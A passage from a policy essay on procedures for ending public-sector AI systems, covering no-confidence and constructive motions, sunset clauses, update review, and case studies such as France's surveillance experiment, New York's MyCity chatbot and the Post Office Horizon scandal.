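A council could adopt a short procedure modelled on the ordinary vote of no confidence. The motion would name one use of one system, such as "screening applications for social assistance", and the date on which that use must end. Its supporters could cite a fault but would not have to.

A fifth of the council's members should be enough to introduce a motion of no confidence. Ten days' notice would give the deploying body time to publish the system's error rates, running costs and contract terms, and give critics time to respond. If the system could hurt people during those ten days, the council should be able to suspend it at once and debate the motion afterwards.

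The motion should pass if more members vote for it than against it, provided that at least half the council is present. France and Germany require a majority of all members to remove a government, partly to protect the government's claim to public support, which a classifier lacks. Under that rule, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against the motion, but a member who cannot decide should not automatically count as a supporter of the classifier.

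The mayor often heads the administration that runs the system, so a mayoral veto would let the head of the deploying body overrule the withdrawal. Gloria's promise removed that obstacle in San Diego, but if the mayor had vetoed the motion, the council would have needed six of its nine votes to override the veto. The simplest remedy is to exempt these motions from the veto, if the city's charter allows it.

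Like a bar on repeat recall votes, any limit on repeat motions should end when the supplier significantly changes the system. It should also end when new evidence of misuse emerges. Without that exception, a six-month bar after San Diego's June vote would have blocked the November vote.

### Requiring a replacement

In the constructive form, the motion would also have to specify whether another system or human staff will take over the system's work, or whether that work will stop.

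If another system will replace the withdrawn one, it should have passed tests on the same kind of cases. The motion should describe the type of system and leave the choice of supplier to a normal competition. Otherwise a company could use the motion to win a contract without bidding. If staff will take over, members need to know how many the work requires, what they will cost, how long people will wait and how often the staff make mistakes. Amsterdam, for example, returned applicants to caseworkers who had biases of their own. If nothing will replace the system, the city stops doing the task, as it does when it takes down plate readers and leaves the police to their other methods. In that case, the motion should say what the public will lose.

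These requirements protect people who depend on a service such as ambulance dispatch. Members who have to estimate the cost of an alternative may also find that the present system, despite its faults, is better.

Requiring a no-confidence motion to name a replacement can keep a bad system in service when its opponents disagree about what should follow. Suppose a council of 15 is considering a fraud classifier, and eight members want it gone. Five of them would have caseworkers check a random sample of claims, while three would have them check every claim. An ordinary motion to withdraw the classifier passes by 8–7. If none of the eight will compromise and the other seven vote against every motion, a constructive motion for the random sample gets five votes and one for full checks gets three, so the classifier stays.

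This problem can grow over time. Staff who once did the work leave or forget how to do it, and a supplier with no competitor becomes harder to remove as its product gets worse. The deploying body also controls much of the information that opponents need to estimate the cost of an alternative. It could defeat a motion by claiming that human checks would take 200 extra staff, because few councillors could show that 60 would be enough. An independent auditor should therefore prepare the estimate.

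Robodebt is the clearest example of the danger of a strict constructive rule. Its central calculation was unlawful, so nothing should have replaced it, at least until the department had a lawful method. A rule that allowed withdrawal only with a working substitute would have let the department argue that it had no other way to find so many debts.

Countries use constructive votes because a state always needs a government. A city can suspend the work of most public AI systems for a few months, so the council should normally use the ordinary vote and reserve the constructive vote for services whose interruption could endanger people. When it first approves a system, the council should decide which rule applies, because an agency that could classify its own software during a dispute would have a strong reason to call it essential.

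Even an essential system should remain removable. When seeking approval, the deploying body could file a fallback plan with named staff and a budget, and then rehearse it once a year after approval. A motion to end the system could name that plan if members could not agree on anything better. In the council of 15, the eight opponents would then have an alternative to vote for, though some might think it only tolerable.

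### Whether representatives will act for the people affected

An obvious objection is that councillors and members of parliament answer to party leaders, police unions and agencies as well as to the public. San Diego's record before October 2026 supports it. The council overrode its privacy board and most of the speakers at its hearing. In 2024 it cut many of the TRUST Ordinance's transparency rules, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. DSA San Diego, a socialist group that helped campaign for the ordinance, alleged that the police officers' association had pressed the council into weakening it. That is an opponent's account, but a police union does have an interest in the tools its members use.

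Members also defer to one another. In Los Angeles, Bob Blumenfield told colleagues that the pilot would be in his district and that his constituents had been asking for plate readers. His argument influenced the debate. Critics of the council's planning vetoes had complained in 2014 that if one member wanted something, the others went along. Deference makes some sense for a wall or a footbridge, but cameras also record drivers from other districts, whom the local member does not represent.

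A secret ballot would weaken party discipline, but it can also hide bribery. The Bundestag votes secretly when it elects a chancellor. After the vote against Brandt failed in 1972, it emerged that the East German secret police had bribed at least one opposition deputy not to support it. A council should record how each member votes on an AI system, so that residents can hold members to account. It should also disclose members' meetings with the supplier and the agency that uses the system.

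San Diego's reversal is good evidence that public pressure can overcome these influences. But many residents drive past the cameras, and fear of immigration enforcement reached whole neighbourhoods. People flagged by a benefits classifier are fewer and harder to organise, so they may be less able to apply such pressure.

Suppose the imaginary city has 20 councillors, each representing 10,000 of its 200,000 adults. If 80% of claimants and 30% of everyone else oppose the system, most adults in a district would want to end it only if claimants made up more than 40% of them. The city has only 12,000 claimants, so at most two districts could have that many. If every councillor followed the majority in the district, the system would survive by at least 18 votes to two.

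The claimants' best hope in a council is therefore a member who uses independent judgement, as Burke wanted. A councillor who has read the error rates and heard from people wrongly refused money may decide that severe harm to a few hundred constituents outweighs a small saving for the rest. The procedure can make that more likely by letting a claimants' body force a debate and speak in it, which Amsterdam's Participation Council had no power to do. It cannot make councillors vote to protect people who are unlikely to decide their re-election, so claimants still need the separate procedure for proven fault.

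## Authority that ends unless it is renewed: sunset clauses

A sunset clause sets a date on which permission to use an AI system ends unless someone with the authority to renew it does. The system's supporters then have to win a vote to keep it, whereas normally its opponents have to win one to remove it.

Suppose a council of 15 splits seven to seven over a fraud classifier, with one member absent. A motion to withdraw the classifier would fail, and it would stay in use. If the classifier's permission were about to expire, the council would instead vote on a motion to renew it. That motion would also fail, and the council would have to stop using the classifier.

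A sunset clause also forces a decision about systems that nobody is arguing over. For DWP's Advances Model, a three-year term starting in 2021 would have required a decision in 2024 and would require another in 2027.

### Why the default matters

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. That difference has large effects because passing legislation takes so much work.

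Gersen separates the effort of enacting a law from the effort of defending it against repeal or amendment. Supporters of a temporary law must repeat the work of enactment at each renewal, but they do less to defend it in between, because opponents of a law with a year left can wait for it to expire. The total effort may be higher or lower than for a permanent law, but much more of it falls in the renewal year. A very long term loses most of this effect, since everyone treats the law as permanent until the expiry date approaches.

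The length of the term also changes what permission is worth to a supplier. Suppose a contract earns *v* a year, and the supplier values each year's income at a fraction *δ* of the year before. By Gersen's formula, permanent permission is worth *v*/(1 − *δ*), while three years are worth *v* + *δv* + *δ*²*v*. If *δ* is 0.9, those values are 10*v* and 2.71*v*. A supplier that expected no renewal would have much less reason to lobby for a three-year term than for a permanent one. However, Gersen notes that legislators may gain more from a series of short deals than from a single long one. A supplier that needs a new vote every three years has a reason to lobby councillors before each one.

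Gersen's other main argument is that deciding in stages lets legislators use what they have learned since the first vote, and gives the alarm that produced a hasty law time to fade. Temporary laws are therefore most useful when the first judgement is likely to be wrong. This fits a council buying a fraud classifier, because the council may have seen the vendor's test results but cannot yet know the error rate among its own claimants. Alexander Hamilton similarly defended the two-year limit on American army funding, arguing that each renewal would force legislators to deliberate and give the opposition a chance to warn the public.

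Gersen does not think Hamilton was obviously right, because legislators may pass temporary laws more readily and examine them less carefully at renewal. In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) goes further and argues that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. An expiry date produces no information by itself, so the clause has to specify who will collect the evidence and when they must publish it.

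### The parts of a sunset clause, and the Texas record

Sunset clauses usually end a law or an agency, but they can also end a grant of authority. Kouroutakis (2020), in *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses in Relation to Constitutional Authority*, examines clauses under which transferred authority lapses unless someone renews it. This form suits an AI system because a council can let permission for one use lapse without changing the programme behind it.

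Colorado passed the first American sunset law of this kind in 1976. Texas followed in 1977, and 34 more states have since adopted some version. The Texas procedure is one of the most detailed. The middle column below lists its steps, as described in the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*, and the right-hand column lists ways a drafter could adapt them.

| Part | Texas state agency | AI system |
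|---|---|---|
| Date | Typically 12 years after the last renewal | A much shorter term |
| Review | Three to eight months of staff work before the date | Tests on real cases as well as interviews |
| Who reviews | The commission's staff, then its 12 members, ten of whom are legislators | An auditor independent of the deploying body and the supplier |
| Evidence | The agency's evaluation of itself, staff research and public testimony | Error rates for each group, complaints, costs and a log of updates |
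| Who renews | The legislature, by passing a bill | The body that first approved the use, or the voters |
| On expiry | The agency keeps its full powers for a year while it winds up | Use stops within days, or later if a sudden stop could endanger people |

The commission's newer tally, *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, counts 603 reviews since 1977. The process has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 whose work the state transferred or consolidated, so 7% of reviews led to outright abolition and 16% to abolition of either kind. An agency can be reviewed several times, so its chance of eventually being abolished is higher than these per-review figures. Some reviews could not end in abolition, because river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution are exempt from it.

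Abolishing an agency often leaves its programme running. In 2025 the Texas legislature let the state's Lottery Commission end by declining to pass its renewal bill, after reviewers found that the commission was often passive in critical functions. The state's licensing department took over the lottery, which faces a further limited review in 2028–29.

The commission also reports that 80% of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law, and estimates $1.1 billion in savings and revenue gains since 1985. The commission is assessing its own success, but the first figure suggests that the process changes agencies far more often than it ends them. An agency has good reason to accept a reform if the alternative is closure, and the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that makes the legislature's veto over agencies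 credible.

The same threat can work against the legislature. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests have used the process to enlarge government, and wants to end the "must pass" status of renewal bills. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick used the renewal of the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, as leverage for a special session on unrelated bills, including one on which toilets transgender people could use. The regular session ended without a renewal, the governor called the special session, and legislators then renewed the board.

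A councillor could trade a vote to renew ambulance dispatch software for a new car park. To reduce that risk, each renewal motion should cover only one system, and the clause should allow one short extension, perhaps of 60 days, for services whose interruption could endanger people.

### France's experiment with algorithmic video surveillance

A government can use a temporary law to learn whether something works. In *The Innovation State*, Ranchordás (2015) recommends sunset clauses, "sunrise" clauses (which delay a rule's start) and experimental regulations for fast-changing technology. In a related law review article, Ranchordás advises regulators who cannot predict an innovation's effects to consider limiting where a new rule applies or how long it lasts. Ranchordás recommends experimenting in favour of innovation when regulators are unsure which rules are best, but not when the doubt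 is about risks to public health or safety. The recommendation therefore gives weak support to trying out a system that could itself harm people.

France passed *LOI no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* for the Paris Olympics. As an experiment, Article 10 allowed software to analyse live images from security cameras and drones at large sporting, cultural and recreational events. The software alerts an operator to events such as an abandoned bag, a crowd surge or someone entering a closed area, and the law bars facial recognition. The permission was to expire on 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

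The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, upheld the scheme on 17 May 2023 but attached binding interpretations (Conseil constitutionnel, 2023). One requires the prefect, the state's local representative, to end an authorisation immediately if the conditions that justified it no longer hold, even if the experiment's overall end date has not arrived.

An evaluation committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge, reported in January 2025 that results varied with the operator, the task and the position of the cameras. The national railway, SNCF, recorded 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 62% were false and only 21 were useful.

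People drew opposite conclusions from the evaluation. La Quadrature du Net is a digital rights group that campaigns against the technology. Its *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) says the evaluation committee criticised the technology's effectiveness and usefulness. A speaker in a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, said the evaluations allowed no definitive conclusions, partly because there had been too little time to choose and configure the software. The speaker took this as a reason to prepare earlier for the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps, and on that reasoning even a poor evaluation can justify an extension.

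Parliament first tried to extend the experiment through a law on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounts in a submission on another law. The Council objected to the procedure and left Parliament free to try again, but the sunset clause had already ended the original permission on 31 March.

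The government tried again in article 35 of its bill for the 2030 Games. In December 2025, more than eight months after the permission expired, deputies were still debating whether to revive it. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted the two-year extension, but it was defeated. An amendment from Green deputies, published by the Assemblée nationale, would have limited the experiment to the period from 1 September 2029 to 1 March 2030. Parliament instead revived the permission until 2027, which is before the Games take place.

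A few months later Parliament extended the experiment again. In May 2026 the Sénat debated an article whose title referred to prolonging and widening it. The resulting law, known as RIPOST, extends the experiment until 2030. According to La Quadrature du Net, article 50 also allows the software to be used around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. Authorisations, which used to last a few weeks, can now last three months, and officials can renew them for as long as the threat persists.

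RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the RIPOST law on 14 August. Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026) reports that the law had appeared in the official journal by 1 September. A permission due to last less than two years could therefore span about seven, with a gap after the first expiry.

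Laurent Nuñez, the minister behind RIPOST, was the Paris police chief during the 2024 Games and argued for an extension soon afterwards. His experience made him a useful witness, but it also meant a former user of the system was proposing its renewal. La Quadrature du Net asks whether the evaluation committee will continue, a question that matters more now that the software can be used in many more places.

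Short authorisations can also leave people too little time to challenge them. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale quotes a warning about this from the Defender of Rights, France's independent rights watchdog. The Paris police signed one authorisation on 25 July 2024 for use the next day, when the Games opened. A clause that relies on short authorisations should require officials to publish each one early enough for a judge to suspend it.

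### An expiring contract in Albany and a vote in Arizona

A contract with an end date can work like a sunset clause. Albany, California, had 34 licence-plate cameras under a contract with Flock Safety that expired on 11 September 2026. Three days earlier, the city council considered replacing them with a smaller Motorola network at up to 24 locations. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that four members voted to reject the new contract and the fifth, Vice Mayor Jennifer Hansen-Romero, abstained and asked for more data.

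In Albany, the police needed a majority to approve the new camera contract, so opponents did not have to pass a motion to cancel it. Abstentions could not help the police reach that majority. Councilman John Miki wanted officers to have the right tools but voted no, saying residents did not trust the companies that gathered the data or others who might gain access to it. Many speakers feared that immigration authorities would use the records.

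A contract is still a poor substitute for a sunset clause. Many contracts renew automatically unless the customer gives notice, which puts the burden back on opponents. When a contract does end, the city loses one supplier but keeps its permission to use the technology, so three votes for Motorola would have kept plate readers in Albany. Aleksey reports that it was not immediately clear what would happen to the Flock cameras after the contract ended. A sunset clause should specify which official must switch the system off, when the equipment must be removed, and what happens to the stored data.

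Arizona lets voters decide whether to renew traffic camera programmes. Proposition 319 covers speed and red-light cameras, many of which use little or no AI. It won 61% of the vote on 3 November 2026, according to *Arizona Voters Approve Prop 319, Forcing Local Ballot Fights Over Traffic Cameras* (2026) in The Phoenix Focal, a local news site. The site reports that the measure forbids cities to add cameras and requires cities with existing programmes to ask their own voters whether to keep them. Approval lasts ten years, after which voters must decide again. If they say no, the city has 90 days to switch the cameras off.

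York, Maine, requires a popular vote before the town installs new surveillance technology. Arizona's rule also covers existing programmes and makes later approval temporary. Mesa, which has cameras at 17 intersections and in nine school zones, will probably vote in November 2027. The city says photo enforcement has cut average speeds in school zones by five miles per hour. If that is right, children who walk to those schools could lose a good deal if voters end the programme, and they are too young to vote.

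Ten years is far too long for software whose supplier could replace every important part several times before voters decide again, though it may be reasonable for a speed camera.

### How long a term should last when the model keeps changing

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, suggests that a public body introducing an AI system to make decisions about people could adopt a sunset clause requiring an evaluation after about three years. If the results were disappointing, or the disadvantages or risks too great, the body should consider abolishing the system.

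Three years is a sensible starting point, but the proposal is weaker than its name suggests, because the system would continue if the public body held the evaluation and then did nothing. A 2019 bill in the Texas Legislature explicitly made the same choice. It ordered a review of one office but said the office would not end solely because nobody continued it. A drafter who wants to shift the burden to those who would keep the system would need to write that permission ends on the set date, whether or not the evaluation has taken place.

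A shorter term gives the public more control but leaves less time to collect evidence. Wrongly flagged claimants may need months to win their appeals, and French officials blamed a rushed timetable for their inconclusive experiment. Reviews also take staff. The Texas commission has about 30 employees and expects to evaluate an average of 22 agencies every two years. A city with 36 AI systems would have to carry out 12 reviews a year with three-year terms and 36 with one-year terms. With 36, councillors would probably approve most of them without reading them. A one-year first term followed by three-year terms would focus the effort on new systems, which the city knows least about.

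Neither term is short enough if the supplier changes the model every few months. Zuiderveen Borgesius recommends monitoring systems during use because the conditions they represent change over time. The model can change too, and then the council's evidence describes software the city no longer runs, so a major update should need fresh approval.

Approving an update should not restart the term of a system's permission. Suppose a council approves a system for three years from January 2027 and the supplier issues a major update every six months. If each update began a new three-year term, the permission would never expire. It is safer for approval of an update to cover only the time left in the original term, so this system would still need renewal by January 2030.

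The clause then has to define a major update. It can't rely on the supplier's version numbers, because a company can call a new model a minor release. The city could instead run the old and new versions on the same past cases and count how many results change. Suppose the old version flags 200 of 2,000 benefit claims, the new one flags 210, and only 150 claims appear on both lists. The update has dropped 50 claims and added 60, so it has changed the result for 110 claims, or 5.5%, even though the totals differ by only 10.

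A council might treat an update as major if it changes more than 5% of results, raises any group's error rate by more than one percentage point, or gives the system a new purpose or new kinds of data. The council should compare each update with the version it last approved. Otherwise, four updates that each changed 3% of results could together change up to 12% without needing approval. By this test, DWP's promised retraining of the Advances Model would probably count as major, since its aim is to change whom the model refers.

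An independent auditor could run these checks and send only major updates to the council. An urgent security repair could go live at once if the comparison followed within days. If the supplier retires the old model before the council has voted on its replacement, the city should use its fallback plan until the council decides. Otherwise a supplier could avoid review by giving short notice.

### Whether renewal becomes routine

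Critics of sunset clauses say that legislators soon renew everything out of habit. Gersen recounts that the American sunset laws of the 1970s quickly fell out of favour because reviews were expensive and seemed to achieve little. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi judged that the laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. For decades, Congress has periodically extended a package of supposedly temporary tax provisions.

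The Texas figures are weaker evidence for this criticism than they first appear, because most state agencies do something the public needs, and a careful reviewer would also keep most of them. To show that renewal had become a habit, critics would need evidence that legislators ignored bad results.

The French Parliament had an evaluation that cast doubt on the software, but it extended and widened the experiment anyway. Other temporary measures from the 2024 Games have lasted too. According to a report in the Assemblée nationale, the 2030 Games bill made permanent a scheme for security checks on temporary transport workers. The best defence of the French sunset clause is that it made Parliament vote in public each time, and that the permission lapsed when the first attempt at renewal failed.

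Some temporary laws do end for good. Congress let the federal ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004 after ten years, and let the law on independent counsels lapse after renewing it several times. As the end of the weapons ban shows, expiry can remove a protection as easily as a danger. Even after repeated renewals, the next vote can go the other way. San Diego's council voted for three years to keep its plate readers, then ended their use at an annual review.

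In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt concludes from evidence on American states that these laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. Without those conditions and a demanding review, expiry dates become symbolic. A sunset clause for an AI system can meet those conditions by forbidding renewal until the evaluation has been public for at least 30 days, and by requiring a separate vote on each system. San Diego's council renewed dozens of police technologies at one meeting, so it is hard to believe that members examined them all.

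A renewal should also cover only the existing use. France's RIPOST law both extended the period of use and allowed use in more places, so deputies who would have accepted the extension had to vote on both together in the final text. A request to use a system somewhere new should go through the same approval as a new system.

The most useful safeguard is to set a minimum performance before the system starts. The French law set none, so both sides could cite the evaluation's doubts in their favor. If it had required at least half of the alerts for abandoned objects to be useful, SNCF would have fallen far short, with 21 useful alerts out of 270, and Parliament would have had to lower the standard openly before renewing that use.

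## What led public bodies to cancel AI systems, and what followed

Public bodies were cancelling automated systems, usually by an ordinary management decision, well before anyone drafted special procedures. Researchers have compiled many of these cases in two collections, which help explain why the systems ended and what officials left undone afterwards.

### Two studies of cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study by the Data Justice Lab in Cardiff, identified 61 automated decision systems that officials, or occasionally a supplier, had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. The researchers asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They then studied 12 cases in detail, four each in fraud detection, child welfare and policing, and interviewed 23 people.

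Of the 61 systems, 33 were in North America and 32 were in policing or law. Agencies ended 31 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that the researchers counted as pre-emptive. Many of these covered police use of facial recognition, which some of the forces may already have tried.

| Factor in the decision | Number of systems |
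|---|---|
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Supplier's decision to withdraw the system | 3 |

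The figures add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system. They show which factors were present when a system ended, but not which one caused it to end. An agency may also find it easier to say that a system did not work than to admit that it discriminated. The "legal action" row combines ten court challenges with nine cases in which city councils passed bans.

Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, define abandonment as a decision by those with jurisdiction over a system to stop developing, deploying or using it because of actual or potential harm. They examined 40 campaigns against algorithms run by public bodies and companies, 16 of them outside the United States. In 24 cases the campaign ended with at least one organisation giving up the system. Events usually fell into six phases, which could overlap, repeat or be missing:

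1. Discovery: people learn that a system exists or does harm. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for over a year before the public found out.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed formula would affect 1,200 patients.
3. Dissemination: critics publicise what they have found. Oregon decided to stop using a child welfare screening tool two weeks after an Associated Press story about it.
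4. Dialogue: the owner responds to the critics, in some cases by first denying the harm.
5. Decision: the owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or else a court, regulator or legislature ends it.
6. Death: the owner changes to another way of working, and people seek redress for past harm.

Neither study can show how often public bodies cancel AI systems. Redden and colleagues looked only for systems that had stopped. Johnson and colleagues included 16 that were still running, but the share that had stopped, 24 out of 40, is not a success rate, because they chose well-documented cases and stopped adding more when no new themes appeared. Their definition also leaves out systems that agencies dropped only because they were useless. They also write that SyRI falsely predicted fraud by thousands of residents, apparently confusing it with the Dutch childcare benefit scandal.

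Both collections mostly describe an earlier generation of technology. The Data Justice Lab finished its main research in September 2020. Johnson and colleagues reviewed incidents up to the end of 2023 and warn that their six phases may not fit newer generative systems. The Institute for Justice's count of cancelled plate-reader contracts is much more recent, but it covers only one technology and leaves out the places that kept it.

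### Who pressed for cancellation and who decided

The two studies contain several kinds of cancellation, in which different people applied the pressure and took the decision.

| What ended the system | Who pressed for it | Who decided | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about results | Agency staff and outside reviewers | The agency | Predictive policing in Baden-Württemberg, Germany, after a four-year trial |
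| Bad publicity | Journalists and campaigners, sometimes joined by politicians | The agency or its minister | Oregon's child welfare tool |
| A lawsuit | People who had lost benefits, with lawyers and rights groups | A court, or both sides in a settlement | Idaho's formula for home care budgets |
| A ban | Campaign groups, often over several years | A city council | Facial recognition in several American cities |
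| Supplier's withdrawal | Privacy regulators | The supplier | Clearview AI's facial recognition in Canada |

Some agencies stopped using AI systems without much public argument. The Next Web (2020) reported that around 20 British councils had stopped using software to detect fraudulent benefit claims. The Data Justice Lab found that one tool had wrongly flagged low-risk claims as high-risk, while another had made no difference to the council's work.

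People affected by these systems mostly took part as critics, and officials were free to ignore them. Redden and colleagues' list of factors does not include a binding vote by affected people, and they found no consistent way in which agencies involved the public. Lawsuits gave some people a formal role, but of the ten court challenges, a state brought one against IBM and a human rights commissioner brought another. Affected people or groups acting for them therefore went to court in at most eight of the 61 cases, or 13%.

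Going to court was also slow and expensive. Johnson and colleagues report that the lawyers for people whose care budgets Idaho had cut spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts before settling.

Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments used to make decisions about people, who often did not know about the systems.

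### New York's MyCity chatbot

A New York City chatbot stayed in public use for almost two years after its faults were discovered. The city launched it in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. In 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it and found that owners who followed its answers would break the law. According to its answers, employers could take a cut of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could discriminate against tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

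New York City kept its chatbot running, according to *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, April 2024). Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. Officials improved some of the answers and told users not to treat the answers as legal advice, so business owners still had to check the rules themselves, which the chatbot was supposed to save them from doing. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

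Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, named the chatbot as a possible saving in January 2026 while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the news coverage and suggested the cut. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down.

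Journalists provided the evidence. A new mayor decided to cancel the system 22 months after Adams's administration refused to, and business owners had no formal part in the decision.

The chatbot was easy to give up. Building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, less than 1% of the $100 million the city had spent on MyCity, a wider programme of online services, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*. Johnson and colleagues note that stand-alone chatbots are much easier to abandon than software that an agency's other work depends on.

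The city wrote on the chatbot's page that the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website. A business owner who had acted on a wrong answer about tips or cash needed to be warned to check that answer.

### What information a decision needs

Residents cannot ask a council to end a system they have never heard of, so the first step is a public register. It should list each system's purpose, supplier and data, the official responsible for it, and the results of any audit. New York City's agencies have had to report their algorithmic tools every year for six years, and the city publishes the list, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). But each list covers the previous year, so an agency can use a tool for months before the public reads about it. Agencies should have to register a system before they start using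 it.

The city cannot tell from a register entry whether the system works. It needs error rates for each group of people, including errors in cases the system did not flag. Suppose a classifier flags 200 of 2,000 benefit claims, and investigators find fraud in 80 of the 200. The city then knows that 120 people were investigated needlessly, but not how many of the other 1,800 claims are fraudulent. If staff check a random 180 of those and find fraud in nine, the classifier probably missed about 90 fraudulent claims, more than it caught. The city should also publish several measures of error, because Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check showed that the choice of measure can determine which group appears worse off.

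An agency needs a single record of complaints and incidents for each system, with the dates of every update. If it answers complaints one at a time, it can resolve them all and still miss the pattern. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes complaints about banks to the banks, which must reply. Academics have found worrying trends in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that has come from studying them together.

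Outsiders also need access to the system itself. Journalists could test New York's chatbot by typing in questions, but nobody outside an agency can do that with a tool that only caseworkers use. Sometimes even the buyer cannot tell how a tool works. Redden and colleagues report that Los Angeles County officials abandoned a pilot of a child welfare tool because they could not tell how the variables affected a family's score.

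The New York City Council passed a law in 2025 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would examine agencies' tools, take complaints from the public and arrange for corrections. The office was due by June 2026, and the city budgeted $1.4 million for six staff. In July, City & State found no sign that it existed. A drafter who relies on a new oversight office for evidence should say who will do its work until it opens.

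### Individual reports, and the supplier's conflict of interest

The proposal that Dai and colleagues first published in 2025 would turn individual reports of bad experiences into evidence about an AI system. They based it on the American register of vaccine side effects, where investigators look for problems that people report more often than usual after a particular vaccine, and then study them further. Reports to the register helped researchers establish that the risk of heart inflammation after Covid vaccination was concentrated among younger men.

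A city could do the same with benefit claims. Suppose it normally receives 20 reports of wrongly stopped payments a month, but receives 45 after an update to the system. Of those, 30 come from people with irregular wages, who make up a fifth of claimants. The updated system may be misreading changing incomes, or an advice charity may have encouraged its clients to write in. The rule could therefore require an independent audit within two weeks when reports double, and leave the decision on withdrawal until after the audit.

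A lack of error reports is much weaker evidence than the reports themselves, since some claimants will fear that reporting an error could cause trouble with the office that pays them. Because people choose whether to report, an error rate has to come from a random sample of cases.

Dai and colleagues connect their proposal to the consent of the governed, which they regard as ongoing and revocable. But a report is a weak way to revoke consent, because whoever runs the scheme decides how to respond to it.

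A supplier that runs the scheme knows exactly when it changed the product and can correct a fault quickly. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after users began complaining that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. But a supplier also wants to keep its contract. Dai and colleagues warn that an organisation that evaluates its own system may define the problem too narrowly or ignore the results. Johnson and colleagues report that independent investigators revealed flaws in a sepsis prediction model that the American firm Epic had supplied to several hundred hospitals. Epic then overhauled the model.

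The deploying body has a similar conflict of interest. An outside organisation has less to lose, but it may know little beyond what people choose to report. An ombudsman or public auditor should therefore collect the reports and have a legal right to the logs. The auditor, not the supplier, should pick the cases to test. The supplier could comment on the findings before publication. If it withheld records, whoever was deciding on withdrawal could assume that those records would have counted against the product.

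### Horizon: known faults and a replacement still to come

Britain's Post Office kept using Horizon, an accounting system, for decades after people knew it could produce false figures. Horizon is conventional software, not AI, but the case shows what can happen when the organisations with the best evidence about a system also want to defend it.

The state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in about September 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, already knew that bugs could make a branch's accounts show losses that had never happened. Branch managers, known as postmasters, began complaining almost at once. Senior Post Office staff knew or should have known of the problem, but the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

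The Post Office relied on Horizon data to prosecute people in England and Wales until 2013. Across the United Kingdom, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses. In 2019, 20 years after the first branches received the system, about 555 claimants won their main arguments in the High Court.

The Post Office used Horizon both to run its branches and to prove that postmasters owed money. It did not need to prosecute postmasters to keep the branches open, so it could have stopped using the data as proof while it looked for a replacement. A rule that allowed a court or regulator to end one use of a system would have protected postmasters without closing any branches.

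Replacing the software has been much harder. The Post Office tried to build a successor itself, but government reviewers rated the project "currently unachievable" as its budget rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reported that the Post Office then abandoned the project and turned to outside suppliers.

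By August 2026 the Post Office had signed contracts with all the suppliers for the Horizon replacement. The consultancy Accenture is taking over the daily running of Horizon from Fujitsu and building part of the new system, while OneView Commerce will supply the till software. The Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* says the new system will be introduced in phases but gives no dates, because the Post Office was still working out the timetable. Branches continue to use Horizon in the meantime. Fujitsu's contract runs until 31 March 2027, but a procurement notice warns that the Post Office may need another six to 12 months, which could keep Fujitsu involved until 2028.

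The version in use dates from 2017. The inquiry's chair at first assumed it was more robust than earlier versions, but later wrote that evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters had cast doubt on this.

### Carrying out a shutdown

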